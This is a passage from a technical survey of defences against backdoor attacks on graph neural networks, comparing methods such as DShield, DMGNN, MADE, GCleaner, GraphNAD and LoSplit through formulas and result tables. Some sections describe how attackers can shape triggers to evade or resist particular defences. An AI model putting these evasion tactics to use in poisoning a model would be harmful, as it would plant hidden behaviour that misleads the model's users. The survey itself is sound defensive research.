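Some ASRs remain high after the defence, but not all of them indicate a surviving backdoor. SBA still succeeded on 35.9% of PubMed nodes, but when Yu and colleagues tested attacks on PubMed models trained without triggers, most still had ASRs of 38% to 40%, probably because PubMed has only three classes. GB-FGSM, which attaches one optimised node to each host, is harder to dismiss. It kept an ASR of 35.7% on OGB-arxiv, where the other triggers tested on unpoisoned models succeeded less than 5% of the time.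 Its trigger is also of a kind that can fool a clean model, so testing it on an unpoisoned model would help to explain the failure.

Yu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their triggers to look normal to a self-supervised model of their own. On Cora, this adaptive version of UGBA reached an attack success rate of only 4.4%, though clean accuracy dropped from 84.1% to 76.9%. The attacker can't copy the defender's self-supervised model exactly, because the defender trains it later, on the finished poisoned graph. DShield also handled two attacks with different target labels in the same graph, whereas RIGBD's stopping rule allows for only one target label. For one combination of UGBA and GCBA on Cora, DShield reduced the attack success rate from 88.1% to 3.9%.

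Removing parts of DShield showed that each measurement defends against a different kind of attack. Without the reconstruction task, UGBA's attack success rate on Cora rose to 63.8%, while GCBA's stayed below 1%. Without compression of the important features, GCBA's rate rose to 74.5% and UGBA's stayed near zero. The paper does not similarly compare discarding the flagged nodes with penalising them.

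A modified version of DShield flags whole graphs instead of nodes. On PROTEINS, it cut the success rate of a random subgraph attack from 100% to 0%, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 74.6%. DShield is slow, taking about 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, or three with a faster software library.

### Deleting only the trigger

The host's own features and its other neighbours are still useful after an attack, so *DMGNN* tries to remove only the trigger. It looks for the trigger using counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that flips a prediction. For a host, that change should be removing the trigger, even if the trigger's features look ordinary.

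DMGNN searches for such changes with a diffusion model. It adds random noise to a graph's edges in stages, then trains a network to reverse the process and produce a cleaned graph $\bar G$. The training loss is $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_d$, where $\mathcal{L}_d$ keeps the result close to the original graph and, averaged over graphs and noise levels,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log\big(1 - f(\bar G)_{\hat y}\big)$$

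Here $\hat y$ is the original label. The loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when the model no longer gives that label to the cleaned graph. If $\lambda$ is too small, DMGNN misses well-disguised triggers, and if $\lambda$ is too large, the explanations no longer resemble real graph structure. DMGNN uses $\lambda = 0.1$.

DMGNN finds the target label by testing each class's explanations on nodes from other classes. A trigger should push nearly all of these nodes into the target class, while natural evidence for a class should push nodes into that class less consistently.

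The second stage, reverse sampling pruning, chooses among a host's possible explanations. It starts from random small graphs and repeatedly denoises them while favouring structures that the model associates with the target label. It keeps candidates that the model assigns to that label with at least 0.9 confidence. It then deletes the candidate whose removal makes the model most confident that the host belongs to another class.

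With 3% of the training data poisoned, DMGNN reduced the attack success rates (ASRs) of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to between 0.5% and 2.5% on four datasets. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average and by 3.4 at most. Without the counterfactual loss, DPGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 71.8%. Without reverse sampling, the ASR still fell substantially, but accuracy on PubMed was more than 20% lower, which suggests that this version also deleted a lot of legitimate information.

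### Masking the trigger and unlearning it

Discarding data is especially harmful in graph classification, where a dataset may contain only a few hundred graphs and most of each poisoned graph is clean. Lin, Li and Wang (2024), in *MADE*, first tried the standard method from image classification, which isolates suspicious examples and trains the model to get their labels wrong. On PROTEINS, eliminating the backdoor this way reduced accuracy by more than 15%. They suspect that the model was also unlearning the clean parts of the isolated graphs.

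MADE first isolates suspicious training graphs. It calculates each graph's homophily, the average cosine similarity between the features of linked nodes, and flags graphs whose homophily is more than one standard deviation from the average. In the AIDS dataset, clean graphs had an average homophily of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for graphs with a GTA trigger. If this test flags too few graphs, MADE adds those with the lowest training loss. On AIDS, 82% of the isolated graphs were poisoned, compared with 34% when the defender used only the loss. In that test, the defender isolated 10% of the graphs, the same share that the attacker had poisoned.

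The next step is to mask the trigger inside each graph. At every layer, a learned projection turns the vector of node $i$ into a new vector $p_i$, and the node's score is the average cosine similarity between its projection and those of its neighbours. MADE treats the 90% of nodes with the highest scores as clean and multiplies each edge by

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if both nodes are in the top 90\%} \\ \cos(p_i, p_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

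A clean node that links to a trigger still exchanges information with its other neighbours at full strength. The cutoff also limits the mask, because only three nodes in a 30-node graph can fall outside the top 90%. At least two nodes of a five-node trigger therefore keep any edge between them at full weight.

For suspected graphs, the loss is simply the probability of the given label, $f(G, m)_y$, which training pushes down. For graphs that appear clean, the loss is

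$$\ell\big(f(G,m),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\big\lVert f(G,m) - f(G)\big\rVert$$

with $\lambda = 5$. The second term discourages the mask from changing predictions on clean graphs. The mask stays in use after training, so it can also weaken triggers in test graphs.

Lin and colleagues tested graph classification against GTA. The table shows their results averaged over three types of GNN and includes Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the image-based method they adapted.

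| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABL | ASR, MADE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL | Clean accuracy, MADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 99.9% | 33.0% | 2.7% | 96.4% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| PROTEINS | 100% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 48.6% | 71.8% |
| PROTEINS_full | 98.3% | 40.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 50.7% | 69.5% |
| ENZYMES | 100% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 16.7% | 39.6% |

MADE clearly outperformed ABL, but GTA's conspicuous triggers are an easy test for MADE because both homophily and the mask depend on triggers differing from their neighbours. Triggers that only rewire atoms of the same type, or whose features are matched to each graph, would be a harder test.

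The node-level tests used UGBA, whose triggers do resemble their hosts. For this task, Lin and colleagues build the masks directly from the suspected nodes and skip the learned projection. The average ASR fell to 3.3% or less on all four datasets, while average accuracy fell by two to four points. Accuracy fell much further for some combinations of model and dataset, from 79.3% to 64.9% for GraphSAGE on Cora and from 81.9% to 71.7% for the GCN on PubMed.

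### Discarding, masking or training against a trigger

Discarding a host node or its trigger prevents the model from learning from that example but doesn't train it to resist the trigger. How well the attack still works depends on how many triggers the defender misses and how well the trigger works on a clean model. Masking only the trigger preserves more clean data than discarding the host, but the defender must locate the trigger itself. Training the model to resist the trigger requires finding only the host, and that resistance can extend to copies the defender missed.

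The penalties of the three defences that train against triggers behave differently as the model learns. The table, calculated from the loss formulas, shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the target label's raw score for a single flagged example. DShield's values have not been multiplied by $\gamma$.

| Model's confidence in the target label | RIGBD | DShield | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
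| 50% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Once the model stops predicting the attacker's label, MADE's penalty has almost no effect and DShield's weakens. RIGBD's penalty is strongest at that point, so it could keep training the model against the trigger long after the backdoor is gone.

RIGBD's results are consistent with this kind of overcorrection. On Cora, DPGBA's triggers caused a model trained without them to predict the target label 34.7% of the time, but the RIGBD model did so only 0.01% of the time. The RIGBD model has probably learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label, rather than merely to ignore it. An attacker might be able to exploit this by attaching the trigger to nodes that belong to the target class. If the target label were "legitimate account", for example, the trigger could make someone else's legitimate account look fraudulent.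 Measuring accuracy on target-class nodes with triggers attached would test for this.

The direct comparisons don't settle which treatment is best. Training against the trigger clearly beat deletion in RIGBD's test, but DMGNN, which deletes, had lower attack success rates and higher accuracy than RIGBD in DMGNN's own experiments. The deletions also differed, since RIGBD's comparison removed whole hosts after finding only a few of them, while DMGNN removes a carefully chosen subgraph.

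### Hosts without their true labels

*DMGNN* criticises RIGBD for not restoring the true labels of the nodes it flags. RIGBD's loss trains the model not to assign a host to the target class, but does not supply the host's correct class. If the attacker takes most hosts from one class, the model loses many correct examples of that class and could become less accurate on it.

How serious this problem is depends on the number of classes and hosts. With two classes, ruling out the target label leaves only the true one, but on OGB-arxiv it leaves 39 possibilities. Yu and colleagues poison 160 of the 29,091 labelled nodes there, and an average class has about 727. Losing the hosts' labels would hardly matter if the hosts were spread across the classes, but if they all came from one class of average size, that class would lose 22% of its labels.

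To test the criticism, the DMGNN experiments put different numbers of poisoned nodes in each class. RIGBD's clean accuracy was on average 5.0 points below the undefended model's, and its ASRs were between 5.5% and 12.8%. Both results are much worse than in RIGBD's own paper. But pruning dissimilar edges, which doesn't involve flagged hosts or missing labels, also lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points on average here, compared with at most 2.1 in RIGBD's experiments. Much of the difference may come from the setup, which used another type of GNN. The DMGNN paper reports neither accuracy by class nor a comparison with evenly spread poisoning, so the harm from missing labels is plausible but unproven.

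DMGNN has a similar problem. Deleting a trigger from the training graph doesn't correct the false label on its host, and the paper doesn't explain which label the host has afterwards. The defender could relabel the host with the model's prediction without the trigger, but that prediction may be wrong.

A clean-label attack leaves the labels of poisoned nodes correct, so DShield's penalty trains the model not to predict the correct label for flagged nodes. This may contribute to DShield's accuracy loss against GCBA on Cora. Restoring the nodes' features and keeping their labels would be better, but the defender would have to know what the features were before the attack.

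## Repairing a delivered model with little clean data, 2024 to 2025

Someone who downloads a finished model has no poisoned graphs to search for triggers or hosts, but may have a few dozen clean graphs. Two papers that share several authors present methods intended to remove a backdoor using only those clean graphs. *No Matter What You Do* presents GCleaner, which reconstructs a trigger from the model's behaviour and trains the model to ignore it. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* presents GraphNAD, which doesn't use a trigger. Both papers report tests only on graph classification.

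### Why fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

The simplest repair is to continue training the model on the clean graphs, but this may leave the backdoor's weights almost unchanged, as in the earlier linear example. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which studies image models, suggests this is also because the backdoored model already fits clean data well, so training has little to correct. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct label's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. At 99% confidence, this gradient is a fiftieth of its size at 50%.

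*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* measured the effect on PROTEINS, using GTA as the attack. It also tested plain distillation, in which the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model (the teacher) and then trains the original (the student) to match the teacher's internal outputs. The table gives the ASR after each repair for a GCN, a GAT and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums neighbours' features instead of averaging them. The average ASR before repair was 93.9%.

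| Clean data | Fine-tuning, GCN | Fine-tuning, GAT | Fine-tuning, GIN | Distillation, GCN | Distillation, GAT | Distillation, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (56 graphs) | 84.4% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 79.5% | 41.1% |
| 10% (111 graphs) | 79.7% | 63.3% | 35.8% | 69.6% | 52.0% | 30.9% |
| 15% (167 graphs) | 72.1% | 58.4% | 27.3% | 47.7% | 31.6% | 23.4% |
| 20% (223 graphs) | 63.4% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 59.2% | 23.5% | 21.0% |

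The paper's summary, that fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, is therefore true only of the GIN. Fine-tuning might fail even with unlimited clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned image models on every clean sample and found that they often stayed in a "backdoor region", where the loss on triggered inputs remains low. Fine-tuning on a small clean set can also reduce accuracy. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) attributes this to overfitting, because a small sample may not cover the training distribution.

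### Pruning before fine-tuning

The neurons behind a backdoor are often inactive on clean inputs, so *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy. On a speech-recognition model, this cut the attack success rate from 77% to 2%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 44%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2% in these tests.

Fine-pruning has worked less well on graphs. In the GraphProt experiments, it left average ASRs of 28% to 40% and lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. *BadImplant* gave the defender 5% to 10% of the data and pruned a growing share of neurons. On MNIST graphs, the average ASR was still above 90% when clean accuracy had dropped from 90% to below 40%, and on the other four datasets it stayed at around 80% or more despite heavy accuracy losses. The paper describes fine-tuning first and pruning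 afterwards. If the experiments followed that order, there was no later training to repair the damage from pruning.

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) tested the usual order on a model that generates molecules. Pruning 20% of the model lowered the attack success rate to 67%, and 97% of clean outputs were still valid molecules. Pruning 40% lowered the rate to 47%, but only 55% of clean outputs were valid. Neurons that respond to the trigger probably also contribute to ordinary outputs, so removing them weakens the backdoor but also damages those outputs.

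The drop in accuracy from fine-pruning also depends on the amount of clean data. *TARE* (2026) used the same backdoored image model and pruned the same 30% each time, varying only the clean data. The measured drop varied over a range of four percentage points and shrank to zero as the data increased. This makes accuracy drops hard to compare between experiments that used different amounts of clean data.

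### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

GCleaner relies on the fact that a strong trigger makes the model's outputs for different graphs similar. In an unpoisoned model, adding a trigger raised the average cosine similarity between outputs for different graphs only from 0.37 to 0.42. In backdoored models, the similarity rose from 0.42–0.50 to 0.79–0.91, depending on the attack.

The defender uses GNNExplainer to rank the nodes of each clean graph and replaces the $n$ least important ones with a generated trigger. The most important evidence for the correct label stays in place, so the trigger has to outweigh it. A small neural network produces the trigger's features and edges from the features of the nodes it replaces. For a batch $B$ of clean graphs, the defender trains this generator to minimise

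$$\sum_{i,j \in B} \max\Big(0,\; T - \cos\big(f(G_i \oplus t_i),\, f(G_j \oplus t_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $t_i$ is the trigger generated for graph $G_i$ and $T$ is a threshold. If $T$ is 0.9 and two triggered graphs have a similarity of 0.6, the pair adds 0.3 to the loss. Pairs above 0.9 add nothing. (The loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would push the outputs apart, contrary to the paper's own description.) The defender does not need to know the target label, because the loss only rewards similarity.

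### Training the model to forget it

GCleaner next makes a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model to act as a frozen teacher. The original model is the student, and the defender trains it with the loss

$$\lVert z_S(G \oplus t) - z_S(G)\rVert^2 + \lVert z_S(G) - z_T(G)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l \lVert H_l(G \oplus t) - H_l(G)\rVert$$

Here $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the class scores of the student and the teacher. The comparison between triggered and clean scores takes the same form as the penalty used earlier to illustrate BloGBaD's fine-tuning, but uses a reconstructed trigger. The comparison with the teacher preserves normal behaviour. The teacher may still have the backdoor, but this matters little because it is given only clean graphs. $H_l$ is a heat map of how much each node contributes to the class score at layer $l$, so the remaining part discourages the student from relying more on the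 trigger.

The table gives attack success rates for a GIN before and after GCleaner, with clean data equal to 3% of each dataset, or about 35 graphs for Bitcoin and 150 for COLLAB.

| Dataset | SBA | Important nodes | GTA | Motif-Backdoor | Largest accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79.0% → 0.0% | 84.7% → 0.4% | 91.2% → 3.4% | 86.1% → 0.7% | 1.5 |
| COLLAB | 77.5% → 2.5% | 79.4% → 3.3% | 83.1% → 2.0% | 81.5% → 4.9% | 1.9 |
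| AIDS | 95.8% → 6.6% | 96.8% → 6.8% | 99.0% → 2.0% | 95.9% → 4.1% | 2.7 |
| Fingerprint | 94.3% → 6.9% | 97.9% → 3.1% | 100% → 6.9% | 99.0% → 5.2% | 2.0 |

With only 1% clean data, the ASR stayed below 10% on all four datasets. For comparison, the paper reports results for models trained on AIDS after XGBD had removed suspicious graphs from the poisoned training set. These models had ASRs between 9.3% and 32.3%, so enough poisoned graphs escaped detection to keep part of the backdoor working.

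The Bitcoin results are weak evidence. About 72% of the graphs belong to the non-target class, so a model that never predicted the target label would have an ASR of zero and an accuracy of about 72%. The repaired models' accuracy was only 67% to 68%.

Each part of the loss contributed to the result for SBA on AIDS. Matching the student's scores with and without the trigger reduced the ASR to 9.7%, but accuracy fell from 97.1% to 79.1%. Adding the teacher raised accuracy to 92.4% but also raised the ASR to 13.0%. Adding heat maps computed from gradients then lowered the ASR to 6.6% and raised accuracy to 95.4%. With heat maps from GNNExplainer instead, the ASR was 17.0%, worse than with no maps.

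### Aligning attention without a trigger

GraphNAD also uses a fine-tuned teacher and the original model as the student, but both see only clean graphs. It adapts neural attention distillation (NAD), an image defence that aligns the parts of an input to which two models respond most strongly. For node $v$ at layer $l$, GraphNAD defines attention as

$$a_v^{(l)} = \frac{d_v}{d_{\max}} \sum_i \big|h_{v,i}^{(l)}\big|^p$$

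where $h_{v,i}^{(l)}$ is entry $i$ of the node's vector, $d_v$ is the node's degree and $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph. Suppose the best-connected node has a vector of (3, 1), and a node with half as many edges has (1, 1). Their attention scores are 4 and 1 for $p = 1$, but 10 and 1 for $p = 2$. Raising $p$ makes the most active nodes stand out, and $p = 2$ gave the best results on most datasets.

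The attention loss $\mathcal{L}_{AD}$ is the distance between the student's and teacher's attention scores, after scaling each layer's scores to length 1 and adding up the layers. GraphNAD also compares how the two models transform a graph between layers $i$ and $j$, using

$$R^{ij} = \frac{h^{(i)} - h^{(j)}}{\lVert h^{(i)} - h^{(j)} \rVert}$$

The relation loss $\mathcal{L}_{RC}$ measures how far the student's values of $R^{ij}$ would have to move to match the teacher's distribution. It uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the values onto single dimensions to make the calculation cheaper. Comparing every pair of layers worked better than comparing only neighbouring ones. The total loss is

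$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{AD} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{RC}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary classification loss and both weights are 1 by default.

The GraphNAD paper argues that fine-tuning changes the backdoor neurons slightly and that attention makes these differences easier to transfer. This doesn't fully explain the results, because a student that copied the teacher perfectly would also copy whatever remained of the teacher's backdoor. Perhaps the extra losses also move the student further from its original weights. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* found that moving away from the original weights is a promising way to escape the backdoor region.

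The table gives the results for a GIN and a stated 3% of clean data.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | SBA | 96.3% | 1.5% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| PROTEINS | GTA | 95.5% | 1.5% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| PROTEINS | Motif-Backdoor | 42.7% | 1.5% | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| COLLAB | SBA | 77.5% | 0.7% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| COLLAB | GTA | 92.4% | 0.5% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
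| COLLAB | Motif-Backdoor | 81.5% | 0.5% | 79.7% | 74.0% |
| AIDS | SBA | 80.9% | 0.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| AIDS | GTA | 100% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| AIDS | Motif-Backdoor | 77.5% | 0.6% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Fingerprint | SBA | 91.7% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 59.8% |
| Fingerprint | GTA | 99.1% | 3.5% | 60.3% | 59.0% |
| Fingerprint | Motif-Backdoor | 100% | 1.0% | 61.1% | 59.4% |

Every attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points on average and 5.7 at most. The GIN was the easiest model to repair by fine-tuning, but GraphNAD also kept the ASR below 7% for the other three types of GNN in the paper.

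Some of these ASRs are surprisingly low. On PROTEINS, the repaired models misclassified more than a quarter of clean graphs but gave the target label to only about one in 68 triggered graphs. Ordinary errors alone should usually give more triggered graphs that label, so the repair may have biased the models against it. The GraphNAD paper does report somewhat lower accuracy on the target class.

The researchers also removed the two extra losses in turn, apparently on AIDS.

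| Losses added to classification | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 91.2% |
| Layer relations | 10.3% | 90.0% |
| Attention | 3.6% | 89.7% |
| Both | 0.6% | 97.5% |

Attention does the most to remove the backdoor. The accuracy gain from combining the losses is less certain, because the 97.5% in the bottom row seems to come from a different test set. That figure and the main AIDS results are consistent with a test set of 280 graphs, while the other three accuracies are consistent with one of 340. A fifth of AIDS is 400 graphs, so these test sets would leave 120 and 60 graphs for other uses, or 6% and 3% of the dataset. The main results may therefore have used more clean data than the stated 3%, unless the experimenters set the extra graphs aside for something else.

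The GraphNAD and GCleaner papers report identical undefended results for SBA and Motif-Backdoor on COLLAB, which suggests that both methods repaired the same models. GraphNAD reduced the attack success rates to 0.7% and 0.5%, respectively, compared with 2.5% and 4.9% for GCleaner. But it lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 5.7 points, while GCleaner lowered it by 0.4 and 1.9. GraphNAD doesn't need to guess the trigger, but GCleaner can make narrower changes to the model if its guess is good.

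### When the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one

A reconstructed trigger can activate the backdoor and still work poorly for unlearning it. On the AIDS dataset, *No Matter What You Do* compared placing reconstructed triggers on random nodes with placing them on the least important nodes, as chosen by GNNExplainer. The randomly placed triggers had attack success rates of 82% to 100%, but after unlearning, the real triggers still succeeded on 15% to 31% of graphs. When GNNExplainer chose the nodes, the real triggers succeeded on 2% to 7%.

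Similarity to the real trigger was no better at predicting the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after repair. For GTA, the random reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the real trigger in the model's feature space and left an ASR of 17.5%. The reconstruction based on GNNExplainer had a similarity of only 0.62 but left an ASR of 2.0%. The paper suggests that random placement may find a natural perturbation that changes the prediction without representing the backdoor.

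The defender must also guess the trigger's size. Against SBA on AIDS, a one-node reconstruction left an attack success rate of 23.1%. Larger reconstructions can capture more of the trigger, but they also remove more of the evidence the model uses to classify clean graphs. Accuracy fell from 97.8% with one node to 80.6% at the largest size tested. If a model has several backdoors, a single reconstruction might capture only one of them. *BadImplant*, for example, plants three triggers with three target labels by default.

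Even knowing the exact trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, trained image models to give the correct label when the real trigger was present. For most attacks, the trigger stopped working, but the researchers could often find other small image changes that still produced the target label. After NAD, the method GraphNAD adapts, the original triggers succeeded on 7% to 10% of images and the alternatives on 63% to 85%. When they unlearned an alternative trigger instead, ASRs on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for three of four attacks, although the paper doesn't make clear which trigger this figure is for.

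These alternative triggers may not be remnants of the backdoor, since a thorough search can also find patterns that fool many unpoisoned image models. Abad and colleagues guide their search along the direction in which the real trigger moves the model's internal features, but their main results do not include the success rate of a comparable search on an unpoisoned model. Neither graph paper looks for alternative triggers after repair.

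### Clean data from the wrong source

Both graph papers tested repairing AIDS models with graphs from other datasets. After GCleaner's repair with NCI1 molecules or COLLAB's collaboration networks, attack success rates were 9% to 13% and accuracies were 88% to 93%. With AIDS graphs, attack success rates were 2% to 7% and accuracies were 95% to 96%.

GraphNAD's results varied more. With NCI1, the ASR was 18.0% for SBA but fell to 0.5% for GTA and Motif-Backdoor. With NCI109, another set of molecules, ASRs ranged from 0% to 8.2%. In three of the six tests, accuracy fell to between 81% and 82%, hardly better than the 80% a model would get by always choosing the larger class in AIDS. The labels in NCI1 and NCI109 describe different properties from those in AIDS, so fine-tuning a teacher on them could make it worse at the original task.

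A biased sample from the right dataset could also cause trouble, but neither paper tests one. Small random samples can be unbalanced by chance. Fingerprint has 1,661 graphs, 109 of them in its smallest class, so a 1% sample would contain about one graph from that class.

The defender also has to be sure that the data are clean. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on graphs selected from a poisoned training set, and the selected graphs may still have contained triggers. After fine-tuning, the GTA attack's average success rate was still 90.4% on AIDS and 91.5% on PROTEINS.

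### Disguised triggers and attackers who know the defence

Neither repair requires the trigger to look unusual, and both worked against SBA and Motif-Backdoor, which add no artificial features. But neither paper tests UGBA or DPGBA, the node-classification attacks with carefully matched features, and both leave node classification to future work.

DPGBA could be a particular problem for GCleaner because the attack moves the host's internal vector towards those of the target class. GCleaner's generator, which searches for a region where triggered inputs look alike, might then reproduce ordinary evidence for that class, and unlearning that evidence would reduce accuracy.

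In the closest test, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GCNs containing UGBA backdoors, again on data selected from a poisoned set. The attack success rate stayed at 99.5% on Cora and rose from 86.1% to 92.7% on PubMed. It fell to 58.6% on OGB-arxiv and 20.0% on Flickr, but accuracy dropped by about ten points on both. There is therefore no sign that fine-tuning is more reliable when a trigger's features match those of its host.

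Attackers can also train a backdoor to resist repair. *No Matter What You Do* tested such an attack against GCleaner by training the backdoored model to give triggered graphs dissimilar outputs. When this dissimilarity was enforced more strongly, the attack could no longer keep both a high attack success rate and good clean accuracy, because the triggered graphs still had to receive the same label. The paper concedes that unlearning cannot completely remove the backdoor in this case.

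*Fine-tuning is Not Fine* tested GraphNAD against a version of GTA with an extra loss that made the backdoored model's attention resemble a clean model's. GraphNAD still reduced the attack success rate to 7.9% or less on all four datasets, but accuracy fell by 10.0 points on PROTEINS and 12.2 on COLLAB, compared with 0.6 and 2.9 against ordinary GTA.

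## Detecting triggers by signals other than rarity, 2025 to 2026

A trigger that matches clean data on one measurement can still differ on others, and some differences are hard for an attacker to avoid. To work, a trigger must change its host's prediction and be learnable from a small number of poisoned nodes. Four defences from 2025 and 2026 try to detect triggers by the traces these requirements leave. All four are for node classification and assume that the defender has the poisoned training graph.

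### Features, distances and confidence

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* presents MAD (multidimensional anomaly detection), which combines a test for odd features with two tests of the trigger's effect on a trained model. Let $x_{ij}$ be feature $j$ of node $i$ and $\mu_i$ the average of that node's $d$ features. Let $h_i$ be the node's vector in a GCN trained on the poisoned graph, and $p_{ic}$ the probability that a second model gives to class $c$. For each node $i$ and neighbour $u$, MAD computes

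$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2} \qquad D_{iu} = \lVert h_i-h_u\rVert \qquad H_i = -\sum_c p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

A large spread $\sigma_i$ suggests the exaggerated values that trigger generators tend to produce. A large distance $D_{iu}$ suggests that the edge joins a trigger to its host. The entropy $H_i$ is low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one label, as it tends to do for triggers and hosts. With two classes, the entropy is 0.61 when the more likely label has a probability of 70%, and 0.10 when it has 98%.

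On Cora and PubMed, MAD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest spread, the 3% of edges with the largest distance and the 3% of nodes with the lowest entropy. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, it uses 1%. It deletes everything it flags and trains the model normally on the rest.

With MAD, the ASR was at most 3.8% for GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA, averaged over three types of GNN. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points at worst and hardly changed on average. Deleting triggers before training can't easily explain such low ASRs. Yu and colleagues found that most attacks often succeed even on PubMed models trained without triggers, but MAD's ASRs on PubMed were below 1%. MAD may also have deleted triggers from the test graph, although the paper describes pruning only as a way to protect training.

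MAD's advantage over other defences is also uncertain. The attack success rates its paper lists for RIGBD and DMGNN cover exactly the same ranges as those in the DMGNN paper, so they probably come from the DMGNN paper's experiments, which used a different set-up.

Against DPGBA, each of the three measurements greatly reduced the ASR on its own, though distance alone left an ASR of about 15% on OGB-arxiv. Changing the entropy threshold moved the ASR from over 80% to below 1%. *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* recommends tuning the thresholds for each dataset, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the ASR while tuning.

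An attacker who knew about MAD could probably weaken all three signals. Reordering a node's feature values changes its features but not their spread, and a trigger can succeed by making the target label the most likely one without making it nearly certain. The MAD experiments did not include such an attacker.

### Hosts that the model learns early

In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for hosts during training. A trigger gives the model a shortcut to the target label, so the loss falls faster on hosts than on clean nodes. Guan and colleagues had found early loss a poor way to identify poisoned graphs in graph classification. In node classification, Jin and colleagues identify a further problem they call loss drift. Neighbouring nodes exchange information, so the early fall in loss gradually spreads from hosts to nearby clean nodes, and the losses of the two groups begin to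 overlap.

For example, after five passes over the training data, hosts might have an average loss of 0.4 and clean nodes with the same label an average of 1.6. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2, their averages are six standard deviations apart. After 30 passes, the averages might be 0.1 and 0.3, only one standard deviation apart, so a defender who waits that long will confuse the groups.

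LoSplit widens the early gap by using reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction in the usual loss. In its standard form, the loss for a node whose label has probability $p$ is

$$\ell_{\text{RCE}} = A\,(1-p)$$

where $A$ is a positive constant that replaces the infinite value of $-\log 0$. Ordinary cross-entropy raises the label's score with a force of $1-p$, so it pushes hardest on the nodes that the model gets most wrong. Reverse cross-entropy pushes with a force of $A\,p(1-p)$. With seven classes, an untrained model gives each label a probability of about 0.14, and the force is $0.12A$. At a probability of 0.5, it is $0.25A$. Nodes with a head start therefore pull further ahead, which probably explains why the hosts stand out more.

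LoSplit normalises the losses in each pass and identifies the target label as the class whose losses split into separate clusters. It then picks the pass with the widest gap and uses a Gaussian mixture to separate hosts from clean nodes. BloGBaD applied a Gaussian mixture to node features.

To remove the backdoor, LoSplit gives the hosts random labels and trains the model to increase its loss on the attacker's label. Random labels leave the model no consistent label to associate with the trigger, but they rarely match the true label. On OGB-arxiv, which has 40 classes, only about one in 40 would be correct.

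Jin and colleagues tested LoSplit against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and the feature-only attack SPEAR. They report that it substantially reduced attack success rates, kept clean accuracy high and flagged almost no nodes in unpoisoned graphs. Removing the reverse loss, the choice of pass or the repair step made the defence much weaker.

Independent results support the claim that loss-based methods need adapting to graphs. Pan, Chen and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, an image defence that looks for low losses early in training, on OGB-arxiv. Attack success rates were still 45% for GTA, 79% for UGBA, 51% for DPGBA and 95% for SPEAR. The defence's repair step, as well as its detection, may have contributed to these failures.

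An attacker might hide the early fall in loss by planting weaker triggers in the training graph than those used after deployment. In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang and colleagues built such an attack by randomly deleting trigger nodes and shrinking trigger features during training. Without a defence, the attack still succeeded 73% to 91% of the time. They tested it only against their own defence.

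### Correlation within the trigger and influence on the host

That defence, PRAETORIAN, assumes that a trigger must have a large effect on its host. The attacker can spread this effect over several trigger nodes that work together or concentrate it in a few powerful ones, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

The internal score measures how well a node's surroundings predict its features. The defender trains an autoencoder to reconstruct features that it has hidden from the network. If $x_i$ is the true feature vector of node $i$ and $x_i'$ the reconstruction, the score is

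$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\big)^3}$$

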